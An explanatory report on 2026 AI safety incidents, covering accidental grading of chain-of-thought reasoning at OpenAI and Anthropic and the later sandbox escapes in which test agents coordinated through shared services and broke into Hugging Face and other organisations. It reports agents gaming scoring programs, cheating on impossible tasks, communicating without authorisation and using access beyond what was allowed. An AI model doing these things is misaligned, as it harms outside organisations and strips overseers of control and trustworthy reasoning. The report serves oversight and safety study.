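OpenAI found its errors by building a system that automatically detects when training uses the chain of thought, then running it on records of past training. In some runs, the language models whose scores help determine the reward, called graders, had received the reasoning along with the answers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

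OpenAI first tested whether seeing the reasoning affected graders' scores by comparing a grader that received the reasoning with one that received only the answers. The two agreed about as often as two answer-only graders with slightly different instructions, so any effect of the reasoning was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the instructions.

Next, OpenAI looked for an effect on the models, using a monitorability score that Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had developed. Its name, g-mean², refers to the square of a geometric mean, which works out as the product of two rates:

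score = share of positive cases the monitor detects × share of negative cases it correctly clears

If a monitor catches 80% of the episodes in which a model misbehaves and clears 90% of the rest, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but clears nothing, so it scores zero. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

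Finally, OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments to see how much grading it took to change them. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received, and none changed the properties the researchers measured. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have done substantial harm.

### What the tests could not rule out

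OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its findings and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood mostly agreed with the conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the tests had removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The tests ruled out a large, easily measured effect, but a small effect on something rare could still be important.

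Redwood gives a hypothetical example. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader gave a worse mark only in those. The share of all episodes involved would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning power. The rest of its reasoning would be unchanged and so would its monitorability score, unless the tests happened to include situations in which it would have mentioned power before.

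The comparison of graders wouldn't have detected this either. If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree on 3% of episodes, which Redwood considers plausible, such a comparison can't rule out an effect on 1% of episodes, let alone 0.1%.

Whether such a small effect could matter depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected episodes, the training that rewarded or punished reasoning would come to

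0.01 × 0.015 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thinks the number of affected samples could be larger than in almost any published research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, because most of them used more affected samples than the real errors involved. But they measured other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and a model might learn to leave out rare remarks about its goals much faster or much more slowly than it learns to sound confident. Redwood encouraged OpenAI to run similar experiments on those remarks, which would be a more direct test.

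Redwood's reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying things. Even if it had, he expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts to do damage, because the model would still need to write down its plans. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. If the chain of thought never mentioned seeking power, they would have less reason to investigate before giving the model more access.

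Readers also have to take some of OpenAI's case on trust. Its staff told Redwood that the hypothetical example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have read enough of the model's reasoning to know, but outsiders cannot check this. Redwood found the published evidence reasonable if it made generous assumptions about what OpenAI had left out, but thought it would not convince anyone who suspected the company of selecting evidence to reassure people.

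### Other influences on the reasoning

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if no grader receives it. Developers often train new models partly on text from older ones, so new models can inherit any reluctance to mention certain things. Anthropic traces one case of this to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also deliberately let filters with access to the chain of thought select some of the older models' transcripts for training Mythos Preview.

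Training on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. Mythos Preview's replies to users sometimes contained text that resembled its private reasoning, so training that made those replies more polite or agreeable might have changed the reasoning too.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. However, he doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause, and he puts more weight on the overlap between reasoning and replies. His view is a guess, but it is a good reason not to blame the bugs for every later decline in monitorability. In its review of OpenAI's tests, Redwood likewise warns that hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative.

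### The criticism of Anthropic's processes

Redwood was more worried about how the errors had happened than about their effect on current models. It thought Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6, at least enough to avoid exposing reasoning to grading again. The larger error went unnoticed through the training of several models. Redwood argued that similar mistakes could be fatal with more dangerous systems, and that they would become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI.

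Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on monitorability, so protecting the chain of thought was not among the company's top priorities. Redwood therefore does not take the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work and expects the company to be more careful with the measures it depends on most. That makes the errors weaker evidence about other safeguards, such as the company's security for model weights, but they are still good evidence that a company can intend to keep something out of training and fail to do so for months.

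Anthropic reached a similar assessment. It listed errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during Mythos Preview's development, and did not think they posed significant risks for a model of that ability. But it said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later disclosed errors of its own. Redwood's mistake was understandable, because OpenAI's models seemed willing to describe their bad intentions and an outsider had little other evidence. A company with no reported errors may therefore not have looked for them.

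### What a random check would have found

Redwood suggested that Anthropic could have found the 8% error by having someone inspect 100 random samples of exactly what the reward functions received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that at least one sample includes the reasoning is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. This check is much less useful for rarer errors.

| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
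|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | About 10% | About 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (smaller error) | 0.01% | About 1% | About 30,000 |

Checking 30,000 samples at one minute each would take 500 hours. Even that might not have caught the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples. But the error was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood suggests focusing some checks on stages like this, which may have a large influence on the finished model.

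The inspector also has to be told clearly what to look for, which in this case would have mattered more than perfect attention. In 100 samples from Mythos Preview's training, about eight would have contained a chain of thought. Someone checking that the marks were fair might have read all eight and thought the extra text was helpful. An inspector who knew that the reasoning should not be there would have had a 98% chance of finding the problem, even if they overlooked half the cases.

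Random sampling is also inefficient when a fault is in the code for one environment (a type of training task with its own instructions and scoring). If the fault affects every episode in that environment, checking one episode from each environment will reveal it, even if training rarely uses the faulty one. Developers can also do this before training starts, when they don't yet have a representative sample of episodes.

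A program could check whether a grader sees the model's reasoning. Redwood proposes changing only the chain of thought in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes. Because some graders give slightly different marks each time, the test would have to look for changes larger than this variation. A simpler test would put a nonsense phrase in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input, which would work even if the grader ignored the phrase. One of Redwood's readers pointed out that software companies routinely run automatic tests like these before each release, and suspected that Anthropic's safety and infrastructure staff had not talked to each other.

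Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken one person about two weeks. Redwood, which was guessing from outside, called these estimates wild speculation, and they may leave out the work of adapting the check to many environments. Even ten times as much work would have been small compared with the work of training a leading model.

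OpenAI's detection system is a check of this kind, and Redwood thinks it may reliably solve the problem at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the share of samples with exposed reasoning was about 80 times smaller for Opus 4.8 than for Mythos Preview. Someone reading 100 random samples from Opus 4.8 would probably have missed the problem, so finding the remaining cases will take automatic tests or reading many more samples.

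## How attackers and AI agents exploit bugs in safety controls

Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to grading, and nobody was trying to exploit the mistake. Bugs can do much more harm when someone looks for them on purpose, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the rare input that triggers a bug. In 2026, AI agents under test also searched for bugs in the software meant to contain them, and used what they found to reach other organisations' computers.

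### Rare faults and deliberate inputs

Suppose a chat service's filter misses one harmful message in a billion. If the service receives 10,000 harmful messages a day, one will get through by chance about every 274 years, so a developer could reasonably ignore the fault. But if someone works out which messages the filter misses and sends one a minute, 1,440 will get through every day. The filter's code hasn't changed, but the one-in-a-billion rate applied only to messages from people who didn't know about the fault.

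The danger of an accident depends on how often ordinary use triggers a fault, but an attacker can trigger a fault deliberately, so what matters then is whether a usable one exists and how hard it is to find. Someone sending random messages to a safety filter at one per second would need about 32 years on average to hit a one-in-a-billion fault. If 1,200 AI agents each worked at that speed, they would need less than ten days on average, and the first to succeed could tell the rest. Someone who can read the filter's code might find the fault in an afternoon.

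A vulnerability is a bug that someone can deliberately use to make a system do what it should not, and an exploit is the input or program that uses it. The attack surface is every place where an outsider can supply input. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, because no outsider can reach them or because triggering them would not help an attacker. Still, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) closely links resistance to low-level attacks with freedom from bugs.

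Attackers also change which bugs are worth fixing. Removing the few faults behind most accidental failures does little to stop an attacker. Suppose a program has 100 usable faults, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each one within a year. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer removes the ten faults that ordinary users trigger most often, accidents may nearly stop, but the attacker's chance of success falls only to 60%.

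*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to AI safety and intentional attacks to AI security. An AI agent that breaks out of a test fits neither category well. No person intends the attack, but the agent may search for weaknesses as persistently as a human intruder. Engineers who design its containment should plan for an attack even if they have no reason to expect a human attacker.

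### Whether every attack has to fail

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) sets a much stricter standard for AI safety than for cybersecurity. It argues that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but AI safety must ensure that no attack ever gets past the safety mechanisms. It also argues that a superintelligent system might leave nobody a second chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar argument.

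They also consider this standard unachievable, because every security system eventually fails. They expect developers to end up, at best, with a "probabilistically safe system". Their argument is about much more general systems than narrow AI, which handles only one kind of task and whose failures they accept are no worse than other security failures.

Even for those systems, the argument doesn't require every safety mechanism to be perfect. An attack causes a catastrophe only if it gets past all the layers before anyone stops it. Suppose each attempt to break out has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, and the developer shuts the system down when the alarm sounds. If the attacker needs 1,000 attempts, the chance of avoiding the alarm throughout is

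0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. An alarm that misses 99% of attempts would stop almost every such attacker. This assumes that each attempt has a separate chance of detection. If a bug makes the alarm miss the attacker's whole approach, a thousand attempts are no more likely to set it off than one.

Layers also help more when an attacker can't defeat them one at a time. Three locks with 1,000 settings each could take a billion tries if the attacker learns only whether all three are open. If each lock clicks at its correct setting, 3,000 tries are enough. A developer relying on several imperfect layers must therefore consider what an attacker learns from each failed attempt and which faults the layers share.

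Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compare making AI safe to making a person safe, which laws, education and religion have never fully achieved. But societies let imperfect people run banks and nuclear power stations because other people check their work. It is harder to say whether similar checks would restrain an AI far more intelligent than the checks' designers, and nobody can test this yet. The objection about layers of checks is therefore much stronger for current AI than for superintelligence.

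### Triton's attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant. They detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shut equipment down before it explodes or releases toxic gas. The attackers installed malicious software, later named Triton, that could have let them disable this protection while the plant appeared to be running normally.

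Triton instead caused a fault that made the controllers shut down part of the plant, once in June and again in August. In an analysis published that December, the security company FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by accident. The controllers went into a safe state when their redundant processors compared programs and found a mismatch. Staff reportedly treated the first shutdown as an ordinary malfunction and discovered the attack only after the second.

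The attackers used a vulnerability unknown to Schneider Electric, the controllers' manufacturer. A physical key left in the position that allowed reprogramming also helped them. In 2022 the US Department of Justice published charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Nobody was hurt, and it remains unclear whether the attackers wanted to cause a disaster or only to gain the ability to cause one.

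Deliberate attacks undermine the usual reasoning about backup systems. Suppose a safety controller is silently broken 1% of the time, and dangerous pressure occurs by chance once in ten years. If the two are independent, they will coincide about once in 1,000 years. An attacker who controls both the plant and its safety system can make them coincide at any time. Similarly, someone who wants dangerous help from an AI system can ask for it while its filter is broken.

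### Tampering with data, weights and software

Attackers can also interfere with an AI system before it goes into use. Dietterich and Horvitz warned in 2015 that adversaries could change a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data or the preferences written into it. Accidental errors in training data are often scattered, and mislabelling a random 1,000 of a message filter's million training examples will probably have little effect. But if an attacker puts all 1,000 wrong labels on messages about one subject, the filter may learn that the subject is harmless, while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

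Changes to a model's weights are hard to spot by inspection because nobody can read the model's behaviour from the numbers. Developers can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and check it whenever they load the model, since altering even one weight changes the fingerprint. This check doesn't help if someone tampered with the training data, because the approved weights would already contain the effects of that tampering.

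CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes an attack through the software supply chain, which consists of the programs, models and data that developers get from other people. The attackers posted a malicious project that posed as OpenAI's on Hugging Face, where many developers share AI models. According to CipherWatch, a site of uncertain reliability, the project delivered information-stealing software to 244,000 users, though that number may count downloads rather than infected computers. Hugging Face removed the project after the security company HiddenLayer reported it.

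### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Two months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

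The agents had begun misusing OpenAI's systems in earlier training and evaluation runs, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared service that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | Agents use a vulnerability in the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices disallowed access around this time |
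| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that stopping it is not required |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity makes the service unavailable, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
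| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

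Three outside researchers from Redwood Research and the AI testing organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand complete transcripts and did not pay them. It could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

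### Faults in the containment

The sandboxes needed a way to install software, so OpenAI connected them to the package service, which could reach the internet. The service ran a program from another company, JFrog. The program's vulnerabilities were ordinary software bugs that neither company had known about, and the agents used them to bypass a safety mechanism and get online.

Other weaknesses came from how OpenAI had set up the tests. It gave many agents the same login for the package service, so the agents could leave each other notes without exploiting a vulnerability. It had also built monitors that read models' chains of thought but did not run them on these tests. Outside OpenAI, Hugging Face users had accidentally published their access keys, and the company's own software had two serious flaws.

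OpenAI blocked the vulnerabilities it had found on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out of containment. The repairs only made the agents look elsewhere in the same large attack surface, so two days without a recurrence did not offer even the mild reassurance they might after an accidental fault.

### The behaviour of the models

A secure sandbox would have contained the agents however they behaved, but the bugs in this one don't explain why the agents tried to escape. An ordinary program running in the same sandbox would almost certainly not have exploited those bugs.

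OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting each other's goals. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

The agents had quickly found a way to generate the answers they needed, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to join. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part during the attack's busiest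 period.

Faulty training tasks may have encouraged this behaviour. The agent that first tried to misuse the package service, on 8 May, had a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had then reinforced it. This evidence makes it plausible that bugs in training tasks can help produce a model that looks for bugs in its sandbox, but it doesn't show how much the faulty tasks contributed.

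After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This change didn't fix any bugs in the sandbox. It would protect less than that figure suggests if agents could still communicate, because one agent that found a way out could share it with the others.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This seems right, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack through either the sandbox or the models' behaviour, and neither is likely to be perfect.

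### Alarms and the decision to stop

OpenAI's monitoring detected some of the early activity. Staff saw disallowed internet access in May and traced an alert to the evaluation in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Monitoring that has a small chance of catching each attempt can stop a persistent attacker only if someone stops the run after an alert.

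OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The estimate also does not cover whether the team would have stopped the evaluation after receiving the alert.

In response, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, paused some training and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken, partly by grading how they complete tasks. It will need to keep the models' reasoning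 out of those graders to avoid repeating its earlier mistake.

A later incident may show that the new process was still too slow. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the claim, and it isn't clear whether the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. If the account is accurate, an automatic stop would have helped more than a better alarm.

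### Other companies and later findings

Misconfiguration played a larger part in some other cases. The testing firm Irregular builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of these networks were connected to the real internet. A model that follows its instructions on such a network could attack a real company without trying to escape. That would be mainly a fault in the test, although a careful model might notice that its target was real and stop.

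Anthropic disclosed at least four cases in 2026 in which its models hacked outside systems. Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had gone online on its own and hacked another company (SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The rate elsewhere would depend heavily on the tasks and on how well the developers had isolated the agents.

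The number of known cases grew as more people looked. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notification doesn't necessarily mean that the agents broke into an organisation's systems. Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) describes undisclosed attacks, found by outside researchers, on Australian government sites, the University of New Mexico and others.

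India's cybersecurity agency announced on 15 October that AI models being tested had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the organisations had noticed. The AI companies reported every case, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but outsiders would have known little if the companies had not checked their own records.

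Independent researchers can make the same mistakes as large laboratories. On 25 October, an AI agent entered an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that provides software for developers. Five days later, an unidentified person or program retrieved customer records in bulk. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that WorkOS attributed the breach to an agent that had escaped a researcher's security test. WorkOS also found four gaps in its security that had let the agent in.

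California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

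By then, people had begun to suspect AI agents when ordinary software failed. After outages that November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the homeland security secretary said a contact had blamed superintelligence, although he himself was 98% certain the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Microsoft had a network-capacity problem, the regulator's disruption was linked to a router installation, and JPMorgan Chase had a software bug.
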